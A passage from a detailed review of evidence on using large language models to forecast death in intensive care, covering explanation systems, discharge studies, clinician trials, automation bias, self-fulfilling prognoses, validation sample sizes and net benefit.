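TRIAGE ranked patients far better than the untrained LLMs and about as well as STraTS. Most of its accuracy came from training on outcomes. On P12, Qwen fine-tuned to give only an answer reached an AUROC of 0.864, and the version trained to write reasons for both outcomes reached 0.869, a difference well within random variation. Writing reasons for only one outcome lowered the AUROC to 0.838, a loss that writing reasons for both avoided.

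Calibration improved much more. After the first stage, TRIAGE's Brier score was still worse than giving everyone the average risk, and after the second it was clearly better. Part of the explanation may be that half the patients in each first-stage training batch had died, which makes a model greatly overestimate the risk of death, whereas the second stage used the real proportion. If 14 percent of patients die, one line of code can correct a model trained on such batches by subtracting about 1.8 from its log-odds, which turns a risk of 50 percent into 14 percent. The paper's calibration comparison omits both a first-stage model corrected this way and networks such as STraTS, so it does not show that the elaborate second stage was necessary.

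TRIAGE's explanations are more closely tied to its risk estimates than most systems' explanations are. Deleting the measurements that an explanation cited changed the forecasts greatly, while deleting the same number of random measurements had almost no effect. This shows that the cited measurements mattered to the forecast, but it does not prove that the written reasons did, because explanations tend to cite the most abnormal values, and deleting those would change almost any model's forecast.

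Two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients on a scale of 1 to 5. TRIAGE's two-sided reasons averaged 4.55 for helpfulness, and one-sided reasons averaged 3.93. GPT-5.1, used without training, scored higher, at 4.73. However, it predicted death less accurately on the same dataset, with an AUROC of 0.839 against TRIAGE's 0.873. As with the ratings collected for *ClinicRealm*, clinicians' approval of an explanation did not reliably indicate how accurate the forecast was.

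### Explaining a risk that another model computed

A hospital can also keep its trained model and use an LLM only to explain the result. Doctors often want to know why a model gave a high risk. The usual tool, SHAP, assigns each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk, such as how much a high lactate raised it. An LLM can turn these numbers into sentences and suggest tests or treatment.

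*Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on MIMIC-IV. XGBoost predicted death in the ICU with an AUROC of 0.829, and GPT-4o wrote a report on each patient. For 120 patients, the researchers compared reports based on the patient's data alone with reports that also used XGBoost's predicted risk and the SHAP values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the reports from 0 to 100 for qualities such as precision and completeness.

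The additional information raised the average score from 68.4 to 69.8 with a simple prompt, from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed one, and from 88.6 to 89.8 when GPT-4o built the report over five turns. Switching from the simple prompt to the five-turn approach raised the score much more, by about 20 points. Claude's scores agreed closely with clinicians' scores (an ICC of 0.979) on 90 earlier reports. But those reports came from all three prompts, and the wide gaps in score between prompts would produce a high ICC even if Claude could barely distinguish reports written with the same prompt.

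XGBoost had already made the forecasts, so GPT-4o could not have made them more accurate. Yeh and colleagues measured the quality of GPT-4o's text but did not test whether it led doctors to better decisions. A useful further test would be to give GPT-4o a deliberately wrong risk estimate and check whether its report contained doubts about the number or a justification for it.

Without the SHAP values, an LLM has to guess why the trained model predicted a particular risk. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, using 2,353 ICU stays from a small public sample of eICU. XGBoost predicted mortality with an AUROC of 0.855. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 received the patient's data and XGBoost's predicted risk and wrote an explanation. The researchers then compared the factors it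 named with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values.

In half of the 14 cases the researchers could compare, the two lists had nothing in common. The average overlap was 0.171, on a scale where identical lists score 1 and two lists of three items that share one item score 0.2. A four-step version checked the data against clinical guidelines before writing. It cited guidelines far more often and its explanations were medically better, but they described what XGBoost had done less accurately, with an overlap of 0.077.

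These figures are rough because there were few cases and Llama was a very small model. The researchers also removed implausible values from Llama's data but not from XGBoost's, so some of the real reasons for XGBoost's predictions may have been missing from the prompt. Even so, Zhu, Xie and colleagues show how an LLM's explanation could mislead a doctor. If XGBoost gave a high risk mainly because of age and the LLM wrote about a failing kidney, the doctor might treat the kidney and expect the risk to fall.

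An LLM can explain how reliable a forecast is as well as what caused it. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost to predict death within a year for 30,021 Swedish heart failure patients, few of whom had been in intensive care. They gave GPT-4.1 each patient's predicted risk and figures on how well XGBoost had performed at similar risks, and it explained how certain the forecast was. Clinicians liked the system but wanted more accurate answers to speculative questions, such as how to reduce future risks.

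### Whether the LLM is worth adding

The amount of local data is the main practical constraint. Jang and colleagues retrained the first stage of TRIAGE on small parts of P12. Its AUROC was 0.762 with about 96 training patients and 0.823 with about 480. GPT-5.1 reached 0.839 on the same task without fine-tuning, and its Brier score of 0.103 was better than the 0.122 from assigning every patient the average risk. P12 has been public for years, so some of its records may have been in GPT-5.1's training data. But if the result holds on private data, a hospital with a few hundred known outcomes should prompt a strong LLM and use those outcomes to recalibrate its predictions rather than to fine-tune a small model.

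A hospital with thousands of recorded outcomes can use measurements to train a network that ranks patients as well as TRIAGE does. Such networks took under 4 milliseconds per patient on average, compared with 167 milliseconds for TRIAGE, and they do not need a server that can run an LLM. Both are fast enough for an ICU, so the choice depends more on whether the explanation is useful and who will maintain the system.

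The best remaining argument for adding an LLM is that it can read doctors' notes. TRIAGE and LLM4EHR both left notes out, so their results don't show how much notes would add to a good model of the measurements. Liu and colleagues included notes, and the benefit differed between their two hospitals. A hospital can cheaply test whether an LLM would improve its own forecasts. It would first train a simple model on its structured data, then check whether adding the LLM's risk estimate as an input improves forecasts for patients whose data wasn't used to train either model.

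Explanations are harder to justify on this evidence. A trained model's risk estimate has a known error rate, at least at the hospital that built the model, but a language model's explanation of that estimate does not. If the explanation persuades doctors to trust the estimate more than its accuracy justifies, the combined system could lead to worse decisions than the estimate alone, even though the forecasts are identical.

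## Prospective studies and use at the bedside

All the forecasts described so far were made from records, and no doctor acted on them. At the bedside, a doctor has to decide whether to believe the LLM's answer and then treat the patient, and that decision can affect whether the patient survives. Few studies have followed ICU patients forward in time or shown clinicians an LLM's output, and most of those examined discharge or diagnosis rather than the risk of death.

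### Decisions to discharge patients from intensive care

Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, asked a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each of 398 adults in a Turkish ICU should leave the unit. The researchers collected the patients' data between September 2024 and May 2025. Doctors discharged 241 of the patients, and for these the researchers used data from the day of discharge. The other 157 were not discharged, and for those who died in the ICU, the researchers used data from the day before death. The treating doctors did not see the models' answers.

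| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the doctors | 87.2% | 66.3% |
| Agreed on discharge | 207 of 241 | 113 of 241 |
| Agreed on keeping the patient | 140 of 157 | 151 of 157 |
| Kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) | 0.737 | 0.379 |

The gap between the two columns is weak evidence of which model is better, because the models were set up differently. ChatGPT had custom instructions based on discharge guidelines and a fixed answer format, while Gemini received a standard prompt in its ordinary chat window. In a pilot, ChatGPT agreed with the doctors much less often without the structured instructions.

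Most of the decisions were also easy. On the day the researchers examined, 96 of the 157 patients who stayed were on a ventilator, and none of the 241 discharged patients were. Discharging every patient who was not on a ventilator would have matched the doctors' decisions in 337 of the 398 cases (84.7 percent), compared with 347 for ChatGPT.

Turan and colleagues had planned for this problem by analysing borderline patients separately. These patients were awake and needed neither a ventilator nor drugs to support the circulation, but were not obviously well. The reported percentages fit a group of 125 patients, of whom the doctors discharged 102. ChatGPT agreed with the doctors on 97 patients (77.6 percent) and Gemini on 54 (43.2 percent). Discharging all 125 would have matched the doctors' decisions for 102 (81.6 percent). ChatGPT was least reliable in the cases where a second opinion would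 be most useful, recommending discharge for 10 of the 23 borderline patients whom the doctors kept.

The paper also wrongly presents a p-value of 0.024 as a sign that ChatGPT and the doctors agreed. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which checks whether disagreements lean in one direction. They did, because ChatGPT would have kept 34 patients whom the doctors discharged and discharged only 17 whom the doctors kept.

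Even perfect agreement with doctors would not show that an LLM can predict patients' outcomes. Suppose doctors discharge ten patients and one collapses on the ward two days later. A model that recommended discharging all ten would agree with the doctors completely, while a model that recommended keeping the patient who collapsed would score lower even though it was right. Doctors also discharge patients for reasons unrelated to prognosis, such as a shortage of beds.

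The researchers report that no patient returned to the ICU within 24 hours of discharge, but they did not measure later readmissions or deaths, which they would have needed in order to test prognosis. It is therefore unknown whether any of the 34 patients whom ChatGPT would have kept in the ICU deteriorated later.

The choice of days makes the task even easier. Turan and colleagues took data from the day before death, so they compared many patients near their worst with patients at their best. Median lactate was 3.3 in the group that stayed and 1.3 in the group that left. A doctor on a morning round does not know which patients will die tomorrow, so cannot choose days this way. Only the data collection was prospective. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash only in the spring of 2025, so the researchers must have entered most of its cases after the doctors had already decided.

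### Clinicians with and without an LLM

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether an LLM improves ICU clinicians' forecasts or changes their decisions to limit treatment. The most similar trials studied diagnosis, other specialties or other kinds of model.

One of them took place in critical care. Wu, Huang and He (2025), in *A large language model improves clinicians' diagnostic performance in complex critical illness*, randomly assigned 32 residents from six Chinese hospitals to diagnose difficult published cases with or without seeing DeepSeek-R1's answer. Each group covered the same 48 cases, about three per resident. Both groups could also search the usual medical databases.

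| | First diagnosis correct | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 13 of 48 (27%) | 32 minutes |
| Residents with DeepSeek-R1 | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 29 of 48 (60%) | 48 seconds |

The residents improved greatly but did no better than the model. If they had always copied its first diagnosis, they would have got 29 cases right. They may have done roughly that, or they may have corrected some of its errors and rejected some of its correct answers. Wu, Huang and He do not report how the residents did on the 19 cases that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so the trial cannot show whether wrong output misled them.

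The same pattern occurs outside intensive care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this and later trials, reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In two later randomised trials, doctors did better with an LLM than without one, but again did not clearly beat the LLM alone. The common claim that a doctor will catch the model's mistakes therefore needs to be tested separately.

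### When the output is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study from Pakistan, is the most direct test of this. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to check their output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

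The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with flawed advice. Their first diagnosis was right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the share of correct first diagnoses in the other three must have been about 29 percentage points lower in the group with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

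LLMs can still mislead doctors when they cite sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

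Whether doctors resisted bad advice depended heavily on how they judged the citations. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and wrong answers with plausible support may have come from harder questions. Still, a forecast of death that cites a patient's real lactate value and scan has the same kind of apparent support, and earlier evidence showed how easily an LLM can write such a forecast for a patient who later goes home.

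Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. To build trust, the researchers had first shown them ten cases with only correct suggestions, and an ICU tool that is usually right would build trust in the same way.

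Other evidence suggests that an LLM's output does not always influence doctors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers gave specialists a chatbot's assessment of some patients before real consultations. When the researchers tried to identify those patients from the specialists' notes, they did little better than guessing. But the specialists could question their patients, which intensive care doctors often cannot do because the patient is unconscious on a ventilator.

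### Whether a better forecast changes decisions

*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* is the closest trial on prognosis, though it used neither an LLM nor ICU patients. Oncologists estimated how long hypothetical patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then saw a survival estimate presented as the output of a machine-learning model. Their own estimates became more accurate, but their decisions about palliative care and end-of-life planning did not change.

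This finding suggests that accurate forecasts may not improve care by themselves, and it offers slight reassurance that inaccurate ones may do little harm. It may not apply to intensive care, where doctors decide within days whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. In the survey on septic shock, physicians' predictions of death were associated with their advice to limit care, although a survey cannot establish that one caused the other.

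Large trials that measure how LLMs affect patient outcomes are only beginning. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had LLM support and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It also found no sign of harm. Primary care patients rarely face a decision about life support, so this is weak evidence that LLMs would be safe in an ICU.

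Seoul National University Hospital's pilot study, *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, ended in May 2026. Fifteen participants worked some periods with ChatGPT and others without it, and answered questionnaires about workload, confidence and satisfaction. This design can show whether doctors like the tool, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

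A larger trial, MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, would compare outcomes among 1,000 ICU patients in Massachusetts. For half of them, doctors would receive ChatGPT-5's suggestions on diagnosis and treatment at admission. The trial would not test forecasts. Its registry entry lists it as not yet recruiting, with medical errors as the main outcome and death within 90 days as a secondary one. If about 20 percent of patients die, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about seven percentage points in mortality, far more than advice at admission is likely to achieve.

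### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

Doctors may never discover that a prediction of death was wrong, whereas they often discover a wrong diagnosis when the treatment fails. If they withdraw a ventilator because they expect the patient to die, the patient usually dies, and the prediction appears correct in the hospital's records. Nobody can check whether the patient would have survived with continued treatment.

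This can make a forecasting tool look better as it does more harm. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 50 would survive if everyone received full treatment. A mediocre model flags 40 of the 100 as likely to die. With full treatment, 24 of those 40 would die and 16 would live, while 26 of the 60 unflagged patients would die and 34 would live. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from some of the flagged patients, whose prospects are the same as those of the other flagged patients, and everyone whose treatment is withdrawn dies.

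| Treatment withdrawn from | Flagged patients who die | Survivors of 100 | Correct forecasts of 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 of 40 | 50 | 58 | 0.58 |
| Half of those flagged | 32 of 40 | 42 | 66 | 0.68 |
| All of those flagged | 40 of 40 | 34 | 74 | 0.80 |

The model is the same in every row. Each time a patient dies because of the forecast, a false alarm becomes a correct forecast, so there is one more correct forecast for each survivor lost. In the bottom row, 16 people who could have lived have died, and the model ranks patients about as well as a typical severity score.

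Calibration offers no protection. If q is the share of flagged patients who would die with full treatment and w is the share from whom doctors withdraw it, the death rate that the hospital observes among flagged patients is

q + w(1 − q)

Suppose the model had given all 40 flagged patients an 80 percent risk of death. With full treatment, 60 percent would die, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high. If doctors withdraw treatment from half of them and all of that half die, the observed death rate becomes 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 percent, and the forecast appears perfectly calibrated. A hospital that recalibrated its LLM on these patients would leave the overestimate uncorrected.

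A model's forecasts can also become less accurate because they help patients. If an alarm led doctors to treat flagged patients more intensively and this saved 8 of the 24 who would have died, the number of survivors would rise to 58 and the number of correct forecasts would fall to 50. Once doctors act on a model's output, we cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether it is helping or harming patients.

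### Past deaths as the standard of truth

Doctors made prognoses and acted on them long before LLMs existed. Some of the deaths that researchers use to score an LLM therefore followed from doctors' earlier predictions, even if nobody has used the LLM yet.

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 patients with a certain warning sign, such as pupils that do not react to light. Doctors withdrew treatment from 70, all of whom died. Of the 30 who received full treatment, 18 died. The recorded death rate is therefore 88 percent. If everyone had received full treatment, the rate would have been 60 percent if the 70 had the same chance of survival as the 30, and 88 percent if none of the 70 could have survived. The true rate under full treatment is probably somewhere in between, since doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, but it cannot be calculated from these records.

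A model trained or tested on these records learns to give such patients a risk of about 88 percent. This accurately predicts what will happen in that hospital, but the family needs to know the patient's chances if treatment continues. Using the 88 percent as a reason to stop treatment means justifying the decision partly with the results of earlier decisions to stop treatment.

The problem is worst after cardiac arrest and brain haemorrhage, because many of these patients survive the first days on life support and then die after doctors conclude that the brain will not recover and withdraw it. In the Basel cardiac arrest study, GPT-4 received the same facts that doctors use to judge a patient's prospects, so its AUROC may partly reflect how well it predicted the doctors' decisions. The severity scores that it matched have the same weakness, as do doctors' own forecasts when researchers compare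 them with deaths that those doctors' decisions contributed to. Predictions of neurological outcome are affected too, because death after withdrawal of life support counts as a poor outcome.

Outcome-trained models may gain the most from this. In the brain haemorrhage experiment with four prompts, XGBoost was trained on other patients from the same hospitals. If doctors there tended to stop treating patients with particular signs, XGBoost could learn that habit along with the course of the disease, while ChatGPT could not. Some of XGBoost's lead might therefore come from learning local practice, which would not help doctors decide whether to continue treatment. How much of the lead this explains is unknown.

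LLMs can also make the same error when they read notes. A note from the first day can already record that the family wants comfort care only, or that doctors will not attempt resuscitation. This information is not leakage, because the doctor has it at the time, and a model is right to predict death from it. But the forecast then reflects a decision that someone has already made. The medical literature that LLMs learn from has the same bias, because published death rates come from hospitals that withdraw treatment.

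### Systems already running in intensive care

Hospitals have started to use LLMs in intensive care, but the documented systems mainly handle text. The most prominent report is 第一现场's *重症救治迎来“AI队友”，AI黑科技把ICU诊疗效率拉高至少30倍* (2026), an August news item from a television programme in Shenzhen, China. It describes the model Qiyuan as the world's first critical-care LLM in clinical use. The system monitors vital signs in real time and answers questions about critical care medicine. It takes five seconds to organise a patient's history and pick out key indicators, and it writes a medical record within a minute.

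The item mentions no forecasts of death or recovery. It gives an accuracy of up to 95 percent, but for answers to medical knowledge questions. The headline says the system makes ICU diagnosis and treatment at least 30 times as efficient, whereas the text gives that figure for writing records. The item names no study for either figure. Faster note-writing gives doctors more time for patients, which may well be valuable, but it is not evidence that the system can predict who will survive.

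According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam planned to start testing an LLM-type assistant with 25 ICU clinicians in July 2026. The tool fills in a standard form for the daily round, briefly summarizes the patient's stay and finds relevant passages in the hospital's protocols. It gives no treatment recommendations or advice about individual patients, and clinicians must verify everything it produces. The main outcomes are how acceptable, appropriate and feasible the clinicians find it.

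The research literature makes a similar division. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, discuss LLMs under clinical documentation and cover the prediction of death separately, under machine-learning models trained on patient data. They also note that few AI models for intensive care have been tested prospectively at several hospitals.

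The distinction matters because doctors can check a summary against the record within minutes, but may have to wait weeks to learn whether a forecast was right. In practice, though, summaries can also affect prognosis, because doctors base their own forecasts on what they read. A summary that lists every failing organ but omits that the patient squeezed a nurse's hand this morning can make the outlook seem worse, even if it contains no prediction. Unsupported statements, like those in some of Gemini's emergency department summaries, could mislead doctors in the same way. A general chatbot like the one in the Seoul pilot will also answer a question about a patient's chances as readily as one about a drug dose, even if nobody introduced it for forecasting.

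## What must be shown before clinical use

A hospital that wants to act on an LLM's forecasts needs evidence that published studies seldom provide. It makes sense to collect it in order of increasing cost and danger, starting with tests on old records, which put nobody at risk. In the last test, the forecasts influence treatment, so a tool should reach it only after passing the others.

### A stated decision and a fixed model

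Before using a model to predict mortality, a hospital has to specify which patients it covers, when it makes the forecast, which outcome it predicts and what staff will do differently above a threshold. Otherwise, the model may be accurate but not useful for any decision. A hospital might, for example, decide to invite the family to a meeting about goals of care if a patient is still on a ventilator after 72 hours and has a risk of dying in hospital above 40 percent. That rule can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, because an early meeting does limited harm. Refusing someone an ICU bed on the same forecast would be far more dangerous. Admission also depends on how much intensive care would help the patient, which the forecast doesn't measure.

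The hospital then has to fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, including how it handles missing answers. It can avoid the uncertainty about versions that Kuo and colleagues had with ChatGPT's web page by paying for access to a dated version or keeping a copy of an open model on its own servers. Fixing the prompt in advance also stops a team from choosing whichever prompt makes the results look best afterwards.

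### Testing on the hospital's own patients

The next step is external validation on recent local patients. This largely rules out the possibility that the model memorised the outcomes in training, and it shows whether the model performs well with the hospital's own abbreviations, mix of patients and death rate. Each prompt should contain only what staff had recorded by the time of the forecast, and the results should include calibration as well as the AUROC. The hospital should also run its existing severity score or trained model on the same patients, because an LLM that adds nothing to these tools is not worth its cost.

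A model can be well calibrated on average while making opposite errors in different groups of patients. Suppose its predicted risks are five percentage points too high for the younger half of patients and five points too low for the older half. The errors would cancel out, so the predicted number of deaths for the unit would be correct even though every patient's predicted risk was wrong. Calibration results by age, sex, ethnicity and main diagnosis can reveal such errors if each group is large enough.

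The hospital should also run the whole validation several times and count how many patients cross the threshold between runs. If many do, it can average the predictions from several runs, but it has to make averaging part of the fixed procedure and test the averaged predictions.

### How many deaths a validation needs

A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against relying on such rules, because the precision of the results also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model for COVID-19 patients and tested it on repeated samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. At a predicted risk of 90 percent, the observed rates on the calibration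 curves ranged from about 60 to 100 percent, so a hospital with one such sample could easily have rejected a perfectly calibrated model.

Their method is to choose how precise each measure must be, calculate how many patients that requires, and use the largest number. For the COVID-19 model, estimating the AUROC required 347 patients, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes 423, and the calibration slope 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. If 5 percent of patients had missing data, the total would rise from 949 to 999. The same allowance makes sense for an LLM that sometimes fails to give a usable answer.

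Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, set out the formulas and add new ones for tools that classify patients. If φ is the death rate, the number of patients needed for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where SE is the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For a sensitivity of S, it is

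N = S(1 − S) / (φ × SE²)

where SE is now the target standard error of the sensitivity. Consider an ICU where 16 percent of patients die and a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.85. The formulas give these approximate numbers:

| Measure | Margin of error (95 percent) | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.85 | 0.05 either way | 430 | 69 |
| Calibration slope of 1 | 0.15 either way | 1,100 | 176 |
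| Total deaths, actual against predicted | 2 percentage points either way | 1,290 | 206 |
| Sensitivity of 75 percent | 5 percentage points either way | 1,800 | 288 |

The second row is based on the assumption that the log-odds of the predicted risks follow one bell curve among the patients who died and another among the survivors. Riley and colleagues recommend that assumption only as a last resort, so once a hospital has its own forecasts, it should use their actual distribution instead.

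Validation data for a tool that flags patients at a threshold must therefore include nearly 300 deaths, about four times as many as the AUROC alone requires. The study by Kuo and colleagues had 86 deaths, which is enough for a useful AUROC but not for the other measures. The benchmark test on first-day notes had 20 deaths. The Basel cardiac arrest study, with 309, is one of the few large enough, but it tested GPT-4. To measure sensitivity equally well in patients over 80, a hospital would need records of 288 deaths in that age group alone.

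A unit that admits 1,000 patients a year would take nearly two years to collect data on 1,800. It can avoid the wait by using past records, provided treatment has not changed much since.

These calculations also assume that the model's true performance is known, although earlier studies only estimate it. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes including that uncertainty in the calculation. For assessing a model's usefulness, the paper questions whether studies should aim for a narrow confidence interval. It suggests considering how likely the study is to identify the best course of action, whether that is using the model, treating everyone or treating no one.

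### Whether acting on the forecast would help

Net benefit puts correct alarms and false alarms on one scale. At a threshold t it is

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who die and FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who survive. The last factor sets the price of a false alarm. A doctor who would act at a risk of 50 percent but not below it is treating one false alarm as exactly as bad as one correct alarm is good, so the factor is 1. At a threshold of 20 percent it is 0.25, and at 95 percent it is 19. Acting on nobody always scores 0.

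At a threshold of 0.5, ChatGPT with Kuo and colleagues' zero-shot prompt flagged 83 patients who died and about 154 who survived. Its net benefit was (83 − 154)/435, or −0.16, which means it raised about 16 more false alarms than correct ones for every 100 patients. A hospital that gave false and correct alarms equal weight would have done better to ignore ChatGPT and treat every patient as unflagged. XGBoost flagged 50 patients who died and about 17 who survived, for a net benefit of +0.08. With 435 patients, the margin of error is about 0.07 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for XGBoost, so chance does not explain why ChatGPT's net benefit was negative or why XGBoost's was positive.

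Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains that net benefit is above 0 exactly when the death rate among flagged patients is higher than the threshold. Only 35 percent of ChatGPT's flagged patients died, compared with 75 percent of XGBoost's. Hoessly also explains that overestimating risk lowers this death rate, because patients whose real risk is below the threshold are flagged too. Recalibration could therefore correct much of the problem, since ChatGPT ranked patients well by risk.

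The sign also depends on what the alarm is for. The table applies two different prices to the same patients.

| Who is flagged | Deaths caught | False alarms | Net benefit, false alarm costs 1 | Net benefit, false alarm costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 86 | 349 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT zero-shot, stated risk of 50% or more | 83 | 154 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT few-shot, stated risk of 50% or more | 85 | 216 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
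| ChatGPT zero-shot, stated risk of 86% or more | 65 | 84 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost, stated risk of 50% or more | 50 | 17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| XGBoost, stated risk of 16% or more | 71 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

If the alarm led only to an early talk with a palliative care team, four false alarms for each correct one might be acceptable. ChatGPT would then be clearly better than having no alarm, though XGBoost would still be better. ChatGPT was also good at identifying patients who were not in danger. Of the 198 patients whose risk it put below 50 percent with the zero-shot prompt, only three died.

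A doctor might want a predicted risk of death of at least 95 percent before stopping treatment. At that threshold, even XGBoost's 67 alarms would have a net benefit of about −0.63, because 17 of those patients lived. Kuo and colleagues caution that a stated risk of 0.5 does not mean the same for the two models. Hoessly adds that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of a particular action, which is another reason to decide first how a model will be used.

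Few LLM studies in intensive care report net benefit. Shi and colleagues' review describes one that compared models for predicting death within a year among ICU patients in MIMIC-IV who had had a heart attack. A neural network gave more net benefit than the LLMs Qwen-2 and Llama-3 across the range of thresholds, even though it was trained on registry data from another country, Sweden.

### Silent trials, live trials and monitoring

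In a silent trial, the system makes forecasts for current patients and stores them without showing them to anyone who treats those patients. This rules out most leakage, because the patients' later records do not exist yet. It also reveals practical problems that are hidden in old records. For example, a laboratory result timed at 06:00 may not appear in the system until 07:30, and a nurse may write up the night's events only at the end of the shift. The trial also shows how many alarms a day the staff would face and how often the software fails to answer.

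A silent trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the forecasts can cause the outcomes they predict. Doctors' own decisions to withdraw treatment still affect the results, so the hospital should record when and why they make each one. The trial cannot show whether doctors would use the forecasts well.

Finding that out requires a trial in which some doctors see the forecasts and others do not. If the same doctor sees them for one patient and not for the next, what the doctor learns from the first may affect the care of the second, so it may be better to randomise whole units or periods. Shi and colleagues want researchers to register their plans for such studies in advance and to measure calibration, deaths, days free of the ventilator, time to critical treatments and length of stay. For a prognostic tool, the timing of decisions to limit treatment and the families' understanding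 of the outlook also matter. A good forecast might spare a dying patient a week of invasive treatment without changing the number of deaths.

Such a trial must be large to detect an effect on survival. It would need about 10,000 individually randomised patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in hospital mortality from 16 to 14 percent, and more if it randomised whole units. A smaller trial could still show whether the forecasts change decisions. A hospital should want to know that first, because the tool cannot help anyone unless it changes something.

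Monitoring has to continue after the trial, because patients, treatments and software all change. In a unit that admits 80 patients a month, a rise in the share of patients flagged from 30 to 45 percent would be noticeable within a month, while a gap of four percentage points between predicted and actual death rates would take about four months to distinguish from chance. Once doctors act on the forecasts, good calibration no longer proves the forecasts right, because they can influence the outcomes they predict. Some hospitals might therefore keep recording forecasts that doctors don't see for a random share of patients, and compare them with outcomes the tool has not influenced.

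When the model changes, the hospital has to validate it again before staff see any of its output. The hospital can keep its validation patients as a fixed reference set and run each new version on all of them, which makes even modest shifts in the forecasts visible. It also has to refit the threshold and any recalibration, on patients other than those used to test the result.

### Frameworks for intensive care

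Two groups published guidance in 2026 on judging LLMs in intensive care. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for rating what a model writes. Its 21 items, which include accurate content, correct clinical reasoning and openness about uncertainty, fall under six headings: Integration, Mastery, Precision, Applicability, Comprehensiveness and Timeliness.

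A group at National Taiwan University Hospital began the work in November 2024, starting from older checklists for online health information. After a symposium, 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions, including 36 from Taiwan, reviewed the draft in November 2025 and gave written feedback. The next month, 42 of the panellists, including 25 from Taiwan, voted in a single round. They rated each item as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. An item passed if at least 70 percent of votes were for "necessary". Three of the 24 candidate items did not pass: mechanistic understanding, alternative options and planning of next steps. Accuracy of content was the only item with unanimous support.

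The vote shows what this panel considers important. The eight members of the steering committee also voted, and without them two of the 21 items would have narrowly missed the target for relevance. No patients or relatives took part, which is a serious gap for a tool that might be used to judge conversations about dying. Yeh and colleagues have not yet tested whether high scores are associated with better outcomes.

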